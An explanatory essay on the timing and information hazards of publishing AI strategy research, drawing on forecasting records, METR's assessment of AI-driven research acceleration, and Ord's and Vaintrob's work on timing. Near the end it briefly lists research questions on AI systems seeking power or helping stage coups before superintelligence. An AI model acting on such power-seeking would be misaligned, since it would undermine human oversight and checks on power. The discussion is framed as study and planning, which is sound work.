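# Publishing strategic analysis of transformative AI: timing, information hazards and publication norms

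## What is strategic analysis of transformative AI, and why would anyone hesitate to publish it?

Strategic analysis of transformative AI is research on what governments, companies and others should do so that the arrival of very capable AI goes well. Questions include whether a country should try to stay ahead in AI or negotiate a slowdown by everyone, and what must be in place before the most capable systems exist. Much of this work is public, in papers, books and blog posts, but some circulates only among colleagues. Some authors withhold their work because they fear that a correct analysis would help a hostile reader or spur rivals to race. Others expect to understand the matter better in a year or two and see no hurry. Critics reply that withholding an analysis prevents outsiders from correcting its mistakes.

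### Transformative AI and human-level capability

Holden Karnofsky set out the idea of transformative AI in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. The term covers AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because that definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more concrete one, which any one of several developments would meet. AI systems might become able to do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. They might become able to do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at about the cost of hiring people. Or AI-based surveillance or weapons might drive the transition themselves.

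Readers tend to picture a smaller change than the term "transformative AI" implies. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser attributes this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a far milder change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or of the two world wars. The threshold is still unclear. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale. This vagueness is a bigger problem for forecasters, who need some way to tell whether the event has happened, than for strategists, who need to know roughly how high the stakes are.

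Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, so it differs from human-level capability, which is the ability of AI systems to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Under Open Philanthropy's definition, a system that proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science sharply could count as transformative even if it lacks many other human abilities. Conversely, systems with human-level skill might exist for some time before firms and governments use them enough to change society very much.

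Researchers also disagree about where the human level lies. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes testing for this with the same sets of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) counters that people differ too much in ability, schooling and access to tools for "human-level" to be a fixed standard.

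In September 2026 the disagreement reached the news, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was there, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that one researcher believed the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already qualified, while another, who had been using Astra, thought it still lacked a creative spark. By late November VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, some still contested, in which people set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. An author who proposes to wait for human-level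 AI before writing about strategy may therefore not have to wait long, or, on some definitions, at all.

### Strategy, values and tactics

In a 2019 essay for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival and long-term future, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it between values research and tactics research. Values research, which is roughly the same as ethics, is about what is worth wanting. Strategy research takes a goal from values research, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, and looks for the best plan to reach it. This could include deciding how to divide money and people among several dangers, given how large and how near each one is. Tactics research works out a piece of the plan, and their example is how to foster trust between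 the American and Chinese governments over AI development. They concede that there is no sharp line between strategy and tactics. *Four components of strategy research*, its January 2020 follow-up, describes a strategy as a set of specific interventions, coordinated and sequenced to serve a high-level goal.

Plans for achieving a good outcome from transformative AI rest on very little settled knowledge. Rozendal and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* that "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign". The sign of a parameter is whether more of it helps or harms. A planner may not know, for instance, whether wider public attention to AI would make a good outcome more or less likely. That doubt bears on the decision to publish, since publishing is a way of attracting attention.

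Readers can check a technical paper more easily. VentureBeat reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude over about six weeks. The proof has roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks each logical step. A day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Conventional peer review is taking much longer, but anyone with the code and a computer can repeat the check. Another laboratory can do a rougher test of a paper on a new method for training AI models by running the method to see whether it works.

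In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) suggested that a country far ahead of its enemies in weapons technology might do better to slow its own military research. If it can keep secrets for only about one generation of weapons, developing new generations faster doesn't extend its lead, and it brings both sides sooner to a level at which wars become more destructive. No program can check this argument, because it depends on how fast secrets leak and on what the enemy would have invented without help, and nobody can rerun the rivalry to find out. Applying the argument also requires no laboratory, so a minister who finds it convincing can act on it immediately, as can a minister in a rival country.

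### True information that does harm

Bostrom's paper supplied the term for this worry. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Of the many kinds he lists, the idea hazard fits strategic writing well, because a general idea can create a risk even without a blueprint. For example, the idea of a fission bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He excludes harm from false information. He also doesn't estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so an author who identifies one still has to decide whether to publish.

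A mistaken strategy paper does harm in a different way. It misleads the people who trust it, and, as Rozendal and colleagues add, bad research makes good research harder to find. Open criticism is the usual way to correct errors, and more readers make it more likely that someone spots the flaw. But when a finding is true and dangerous, each further reader may add to the danger. An author seldom knows for certain which problem a draft might cause, because strategic claims are hard to verify and a good way to find a mistake is to show the draft to other people.

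Suppose analysts at a research institute write a memo estimating that a nine-month lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage, one its rivals could no longer undo. If they are right, a government seven months ahead learns that two more months would be enough, and the government behind it learns that it must keep the lead from reaching nine. Either might cut short its safety testing to gain time. If the analysts are wrong, and no lead of any length would be decisive, both governments might run the same risks for an advantage neither can gain. The memo poses an information hazard in Bostrom's sense only if the estimate is correct. It could also do good, since a government with only a two-month lead may be more willing to negotiate once it learns how little that lead is worth.

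The memo contains no plan, but it counts as strategy research under the broad definition that Rozendal and colleagues prefer. They call work on what the world is like "informing research", and the broad definition includes such work when it resolves something important for a strategic choice, as a figure for the decisive lead clearly does. A stricter definition might exclude the memo.

### Postponing research and postponing publication

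People who call a piece of strategic writing premature may mean different things. Some mean that nobody should do the research yet. Others accept the research but want the finished text to stay unpublished for now, which is deferral in the strict sense. Still others would publish part of it, perhaps the memo without its number, or share the full text only with a limited group, such as one government office.

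A good reason to delay an analysis may not be a reason to delay publishing it. Suppose analysts expect new figures on each country's computing power in the spring. They have reason not to start in January, because they would have to redo the work. Once they have used the figures and finished the memo, that reason is gone. Holding the memo until autumn won't make it more accurate, and its figures will become dated. Conversely, fear that a rival will read the memo is a reason not to post it online, but hardly a reason not to write it for someone who will keep it private.

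Research and publication can't be completely separated. Bostrom observes that anyone who gets a good idea will be tempted to share it, so even thinking about a dangerous subject carries some risk. Documents also leak. An author who intends to defer publication may fail to do so, and if the question is dangerous enough, that risk could be an argument against researching it at all.

Publishing only part of an analysis gives readers a conclusion with only some of the grounds for it. Karnofsky's 2016 post is a mild example. He put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, drawing on a large number of undocumented conversations. He outlined how he had reached this view but wrote that he could not feasibly share all the information behind it, and he did not think it realistic to aim at being highly convincing on this point in the post. His obstacle was practical,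 and he did not claim that the missing material was dangerous. Readers would have the same problem with a memo whose hazardous passages had been cut.

### The unpublished documents of 2019

These questions came up in the online discussion of the essay by Rozendal and colleagues. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in AI safety debates, wrote there that he had recently heard of a "fair bit" of AI strategy research and discussion going on out of public view. Some of it, for example, was in Google documents shared among people at places like OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. Dai did not have access to this work, and Rozendal and colleagues did not seem to either.

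Dai thought an outsider could try to join the private discussions, press for them to become more public where there was no serious hazard, or help start a separate public discussion alongside them. He leaned towards the last option, provided there were enough money and people and information hazards did not prevent it. He argued that each way of organising research creates its own biases, and that using a variety of ways helps a field avoid blind spots. He mentioned Bitcoin as an example of something that came out of informal online forums rather than universities, companies or government institutes.

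Caution was only one reason analysis went unpublished. Dai's source told him that private discussions often took a while to become a book or a paper. People held other material back because they worried about information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when any one of several well-meaning people can release a document alone, because the most optimistic of them then decides, and harmful releases happen too often. Outsiders can't tell whether work is unfinished or deliberately delayed.

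Someone later gave Dai access to a sample of the documents, and he came away worried. All the ones he saw seemed to assume that a developer could make AGI both safe and competitive by investing a reasonable amount in safety. On that assumption, the main coordination problem was to stop developers from skimping on safety to get ahead. Technical safety researchers were suggesting among themselves at the time that perhaps no feasible investment would be enough, and that the world would at some point need to coordinate to stop, limit or slow the development or use of AI. If they were right, plans based on the more hopeful assumption addressed the wrong problem.

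It is hard to say how much weight this deserves. Dai called the sample small, though he thought it at least somewhat representative. Two people replied that his description matched their own impression of AI governance researchers. When he then described the private doubts of technical safety researchers, another commenter reported a very different impression but didn't pursue the disagreement, because settling it would have meant talking about particular people. Anyone without access to the documents could judge only from these impressions.

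## Does strategic analysis become more accurate as human-level AI approaches?

An author who delays a strategy paper usually expects to know more later. Analysts will certainly learn something by next year, because they will be able to study systems that do not exist today. But strategy also depends on predictions, and someone who understands current models well can still predict badly what their successors will be like. Nobody can score strategic advice directly, but researchers have scored many forecasts about AI, and the results give some idea of how far to trust a strategy's premises.

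### What a later analyst can see

In 2022 Karnofsky proposed nearcasting, a method that should work better the later people use it. A nearcast answers a strategic question on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one, for example soon and through methods that AI companies already use. The name echoes nowcasting, in which an election analyst projects who would win if people voted today, which is easier than projecting the result on polling day. In 2022 the assumption ignored most of the ways the following decades could go. An analyst who makes it a year before transformative AI arrives ignores much less, unless that last year brings very rapid change.

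Karnofsky also hoped that analysts would learn from repeating nearcasts and seeing how their conclusions changed as the world did. He did not consider this a good feedback loop, but the field had few others. He accepted that people may be poor at reasoning about imagined futures, and he expected parts of any nearcast to look silly in hindsight.

Karnofsky's own first nearcast shows how four more years of evidence could improve strategic advice. He imagined a company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models largely by having people approve or disapprove of what they do. It can also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without expecting a competitor to deploy a less safe one first. By 2026 both assumptions needed updating. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains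 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the top American companies were within about two months of one another. Magma could still delay for a long time if its competitors were equally cautious, a possibility Karnofsky allowed for, but it could no longer count on its lead.

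### The forecasting record

Forecasts made one year ahead should be more accurate than forecasts made four years ahead, so later analysis should be better on any question about a fixed date. But an author who waits will still have to look past the day of publication, because advice is about what to do next. For that author, it matters more whether one-year forecasts made in 2026 are more accurate than one-year forecasts made in 2019.

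Forecasts of AI progress made several years ahead have tended to be too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on risks to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute later scored 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters were further off on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier contest, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters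 both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, while the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was among the best calibrated.

One-year forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, where several measures would stand at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and two of its rounds asked about 2026. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's predictions for hard coding problems, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its predictions for the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success.

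| Forecasters and date | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents, start of 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Same | Score on Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Same | Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |
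| Panel experts, November–December 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), coding problems, in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Longest task with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

These figures do not show one-year forecasts improving. The survey respondents of early 2025 came close on most tests, whereas progress nearly exceeded the forecasts of the spring 2026 experts before their survey had closed. This may be partly because many of the survey respondents were early in AI careers and expected fast progress, while the expert panel includes economists and policy researchers. The coding result is also a smaller jump than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different ones between them, and the new model solved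 five.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, comes closer to a fair test because it has made year-ahead forecasts since 2018 and graded them the following year. Of 69 forecasts up to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These totals don't show whether accuracy changed over time, and even a rising hit rate might only mean that the questions had become easier.

Short-run accuracy is also weak evidence of whom to believe on long-run questions. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected this later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how closely the tests relate to real work. A strategist who favours an emergency slowdown and one who favours patient institution-building could therefore both have good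 forecasting records.

### Conflicting verdicts on AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes many dated predictions, which is unusual for strategic writing. In it, a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that progress across the measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted overall, and it found most of the qualitative predictions on track.

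The grade depends on several judgments. Averaging over the fifteen individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so AI Futures Project averaged over categories instead. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could handle was 1.04 times as fast as in the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the group had published with an error. AI's contribution to research speed fell behind the scenario mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The group could only roughly guess the size of the largest training run, because companies disclose little about it.

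In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that events were several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) In that scenario, software research is 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 as it would be without AI's help. METR's figure is close to this, but it compares Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier pace, when AI was already helping, and METR attributed only part of the change to AI.

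That same month, the writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI data on work its models do inside the company to argue that the original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can handle by more than a hundredfold. Naam is looking at daily work and Zvi at the pace of improvement on tests, so both could be right, but their readers would plan for different years.

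Expected dates have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, and early in 2026 one of its leaders put the full automation of coding at 2029 and another in the early 2030s. According to Zvi, METR's report then moved many people back towards earlier dates. These swings don't prove that forecasters made mistakes, since they should change their minds when evidence arrives, but an author who waited through 2025 and 2026 for the date to settle would not have seen it do so.

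### Tests at their limit

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. For years the horizon doubled at a fairly regular rate, and many analysts extrapolated this trend to estimate when AI would complete work that takes people weeks or months. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the strongest model had already reached.

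METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America describes two of the new tasks, both of which call for judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Anyone who forecasts from coding results alone is likely to expect help with strategy or philosophy too soon.

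Even below the ceiling, equal gains on the scale can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

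*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. That would hardly matter to a plan for the 2030s, but it could matter a good deal to a government that intended to act when models could do a week's work unaided.

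The gap between tests and ordinary work could be much larger. Naam estimates that models at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes, and that the figure for Google is about 9 minutes. Extrapolating from test scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or some twenty months at the old rate, and Naam thinks the gap is still growing. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. People may also give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would keep the success rate down, although Naam did adjust for unclear or impossible requests. His estimate still makes it hard to predict the date of transformative AI directly from test results.

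### Measuring the automation of AI research

How much AI speeds up AI research may matter more to strategy than any test score, because a large speedup would leave governments less time to react. Most figures on this come from the AI companies themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Claude models. OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern".

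Staff surveys are another source, but a poor one. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* later reported that users of Anthropic's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, although the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be correct if people spend the saved hours on less valuable work or if computing power limits research. But a forecast that used the twelvefold figure directly would be badly wrong.

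METR's assessment of November 2026 is the strongest independent evidence so far. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the company's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' are.

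The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, was not responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration and leave AI's share open. The cause matters to strategists because progress driven by AI should speed up further as models improve, whereas progress that depends on spending could slow when spending slows.

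People who accept the same measurements can still expect anything from a modest effect to an economic upheaval. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from various hypothetical results, to find where they disagreed.

### Insiders and outsiders

Until November, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that AI progress was not speeding up, because public models showed a steady pace apart from one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos. Zvi argues that the acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased Anthropic models. Without that data, even careful people had expected less. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

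Anthropic's public statements did not close the gap. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. The review took long enough that Anthropic had finished training at least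 two newer models by the time it appeared on 5 November.

Insiders may know more than outsiders and still judge badly, partly because they have money and reputation at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of their expert panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. METR's assessment suggests that the companies were closer to the truth about the recent pace of research, but it does not show that they are right about superintelligence. It also reports that much of the evidence the public cannot see had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it too.

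People who join a company often lose the freedom to write publicly. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario, and promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him a year later, and he could say little in public while he worked there. The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out only after he left, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

Independent access helps in part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. But the published version of the November assessment lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating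 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

Waiting helps some authors more than others. An analyst inside a leading company will have better evidence next year. An outside analyst will also have more evidence, but it may be a smaller share of the relevant evidence, since more of the important work takes place on unreleased models. Whether outsiders' forecasts improve depends heavily on what companies and inspectors disclose.

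### Whether the distant future is easier to foresee

Some advocates of cooperation between rival states argue that the next few years of AI development are harder to predict than its longer-term outcome. Researchers are pursuing many approaches, some in secret, and AI that helps with research makes progress even less predictable. No government knows exactly what its rivals have achieved or stolen. In the longer term, the advocates argue, advanced AI will almost certainly bring a vast increase in the capacity to design and build things, whoever develops it and by whatever method. Their view conflicts with what the philosopher Toby Ord calls nearsightedness, the idea that we see a problem less clearly the further away it is in time.

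They also predict that provably secure software will come first, because AI is already improving quickly at coding and proving theorems. Rivals could then use that software to verify one another's weapons without exposing secret details. Large-scale manufacturing would come later, followed by mass deployment of defensive systems. Faster progress would bring every stage forward without changing the order, since each stage depends on the earlier ones. If this is right, a government could start preparing for verification now without knowing in which decade it will need it.

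Some evidence favours the argument. Astral Codex Ten described Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, four years later, as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. But that assessment comes from an announcement of his next scenario, and one successful forecast among many could be luck. AI's early success in coding and formal proof also fits the predicted order. But that success was already visible when the argument appeared, so it tests the argument very little, and the later stages have not happened yet.

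The expert panel's long-range views have at least been steadier than its short-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 74% of the experts who answered twice changed their rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. These views could still be wrong, and the experts were far from unanimous. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's importance by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's and a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture's. Their median year for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work was 2050, with a 25% chance before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065.

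The argument that strategic analysis becomes more accurate as human-level AI approaches is stronger for predictions of what will become possible, and in what order, than for predictions of when. A prediction without a date is easier to get right but takes longer to prove wrong. It can guide work that would be useful on almost any timetable, such as research into verification. But negotiators deciding whether a treaty must be ready in three years or fifteen need a date, and forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive still span decades.

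## Is strategic analysis worth more when it is done early or late?

Analysts may do more good by working now, even if they would understand AI better in two years. Analysis finished a month after a government signs a treaty can't inform the decision to sign, and some early work improves all the work that follows. Ord weighed these considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which he wrote in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project. He had in mind several threats of human extinction or equally permanent disaster, including AI.

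### Reasons to work late and reasons to work early

The reason to work late is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far ahead which work will be useful. Ord imagines someone who believes that AI is the greatest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation instead. She could not be blamed for failing to foresee this, but starting later would have left less to luck. Other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the closer it is done to the time of the danger. Karnofsky's Magma scenario is a small example of nearsightedness, since it needed revising within four years.

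Ord lists several effects that favour early work. Course setting means checking whether a field is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if it isn't. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, each year of delay leaves more people with the wrong training. Self-improvement means permanently raising a person's or an organisation's abilities in a way that needs little upkeep, such as through a degree, better time management or political influence. Someone can use a degree for longer if they take it at twenty rather than fifty.

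Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people to a cause can yield far more, because some of them recruit others. Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of labour later, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

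Serial depth concerns work in which each stage has to wait for the one before. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until the ninth is built, however many builders there are. If research on a risk has many such stages, adding researchers in the last year can't make up for a late start. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, so they give little reason to start decades ahead.

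Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. He had no model behind these figures and thought that someone should try to build one. The figures also depended on his conclusion that most of the risk from AI lay some 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, in which the median respondent gave roughly human-level AI an even chance by 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median year was 2050.

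Some strategic analysis is course setting and some is specific research. Ord counted his own paper as course setting, and a memo on whether the field should concentrate on treaties or on technical safety would count too. A detailed scheme for inspecting data centres under a treaty in 2045 is specific research, and it could go wrong in every way he describes. He accepted some early specific research for what it would lead to, where it shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect for the subject or gives a young movement something to raise money for.

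One reader went further in the comments, arguing that a movement needs real research to gather around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. The reader added that trying a concrete problem teaches things that planning can't. Ord's exceptions largely cover these points, but not the reader's remaining one, that the movement might disband or its members lose interest before the ideal moment arrives. That risk is a reason to do the work itself now, whatever it leads to.

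Ord's expected date has hardly moved in twelve years, so the wait is now much shorter. His essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives 2038 as his median year for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He uses the term roughly to mean AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, gives his view as "likely a decade away".

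A shorter wait for transformative AI weakens the case for delaying analysis, because analysts can already see more of the problem. It also weakens part of the case for starting early, because a movement that grows by 10% a year becomes about seventeen times as large in thirty years but only about three times as large in twelve. Serial depth matters more, though, since a line of research that needs ten years could safely wait in 2014 but can hardly wait now on Ord's median. His guess of less than a tenth was for 2014 and can't be applied unchanged to a paper written today.

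### Just-in-time strategy

In 2014 Ord mentioned in passing that later researchers would have better tools. That point is central to *Which questions can't we punt?* ("punt" means put off), which Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar published in February 2026. They call their approach just-in-time strategy, and it rests on a few linked premises.

One argument rests on the premises that AI strategy has more open questions than the field has people or time for, and that AI, together with wider human attention, will at some point give humanity vastly more capacity for strategic work. That capacity would soon outdo whatever a few researchers had managed beforehand. An extra piece of research done today may therefore be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless it helps someone before that point or makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better. If so, strategists should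 give priority to decisions that people will have to make before the help arrives.

Vaintrob and colleagues quantify "vastly more" as 100 times the present capacity for strategic research. Their early period ends a month or two after capacity reaches that level, which allows time for the new capacity to produce something. If AI labour were a perfect substitute for human labour, the field could then repeat a year of its present work in less than four days. They guess that this point is 5 years away, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15, and call the estimate eyeballed.

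The argument also assumes some continuity, so that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding large ones. If AI went straight to superintelligence, the hardest problems could arrive before AI could help with them. The order in which AI acquires skills matters too. If strategic research is among the last, a great deal will happen before then, and people will have to deal with it mostly by themselves. Vaintrob and colleagues treat the order as unknown. They also recommend a low-effort first attempt even at questions that look as if they can wait, partly in case they have misjudged which ones can.

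They contrast their approach with three attitudes they see in the field. Some people think the strategy is settled and only implementation remains. Others work directly on whatever they think will eventually matter most, and others follow their curiosity because they think nobody knows enough to set priorities. The three authors see a place for each attitude, but want more of the field's effort to focus on the next few years.

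### What it keeps and what it postpones

Most of the questions they keep are about the early period. What course will AI development take, and which institutions will still matter? Could AI systems seek power, or help someone stage a coup, well before superintelligence? Which parts of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work? Some questions are about opportunities, such as which kinds of research to automate first, and whether AI tools that help people coordinate would also help criminals collude.

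They look further ahead only to decide what to aim for. Researchers should ask which features of the world at the end of the early period, such as the distribution of power, make later success more likely, and which early actions will be hard to reverse. They suggest looking ahead to about when the world economy has grown a hundredfold. Reasoning back from the very distant future is possible in principle, but they doubt anyone can do it reliably across several eras so unlike our own.

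Their last group of questions is conceptual, such as what kind of thing an AI system is, or how to understand a mixed system of people and machines. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise good new ones, in which case clearer concepts would stay useful for longer. Some of this work may also take many years however many researchers work on it, which is what Ord means by serial depth. A commenter was sceptical because such work is also the slowest and the hardest to evaluate.

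For topics that belong mainly to later stages, Vaintrob and colleagues reverse the burden of proof and postpone a question until someone gives a reason to treat it as timely. They nearly always allow work on when an issue will arise.

| Area | Postpone | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker systems; what legal systems do that something else might have to do |
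| AI safety | Plans that drop superintelligence into a world otherwise like today's | Risks from earlier systems; better concepts for making AI pursue the right goals |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term coups; precedents that affect later risks |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts; coalitions; a little scoping |
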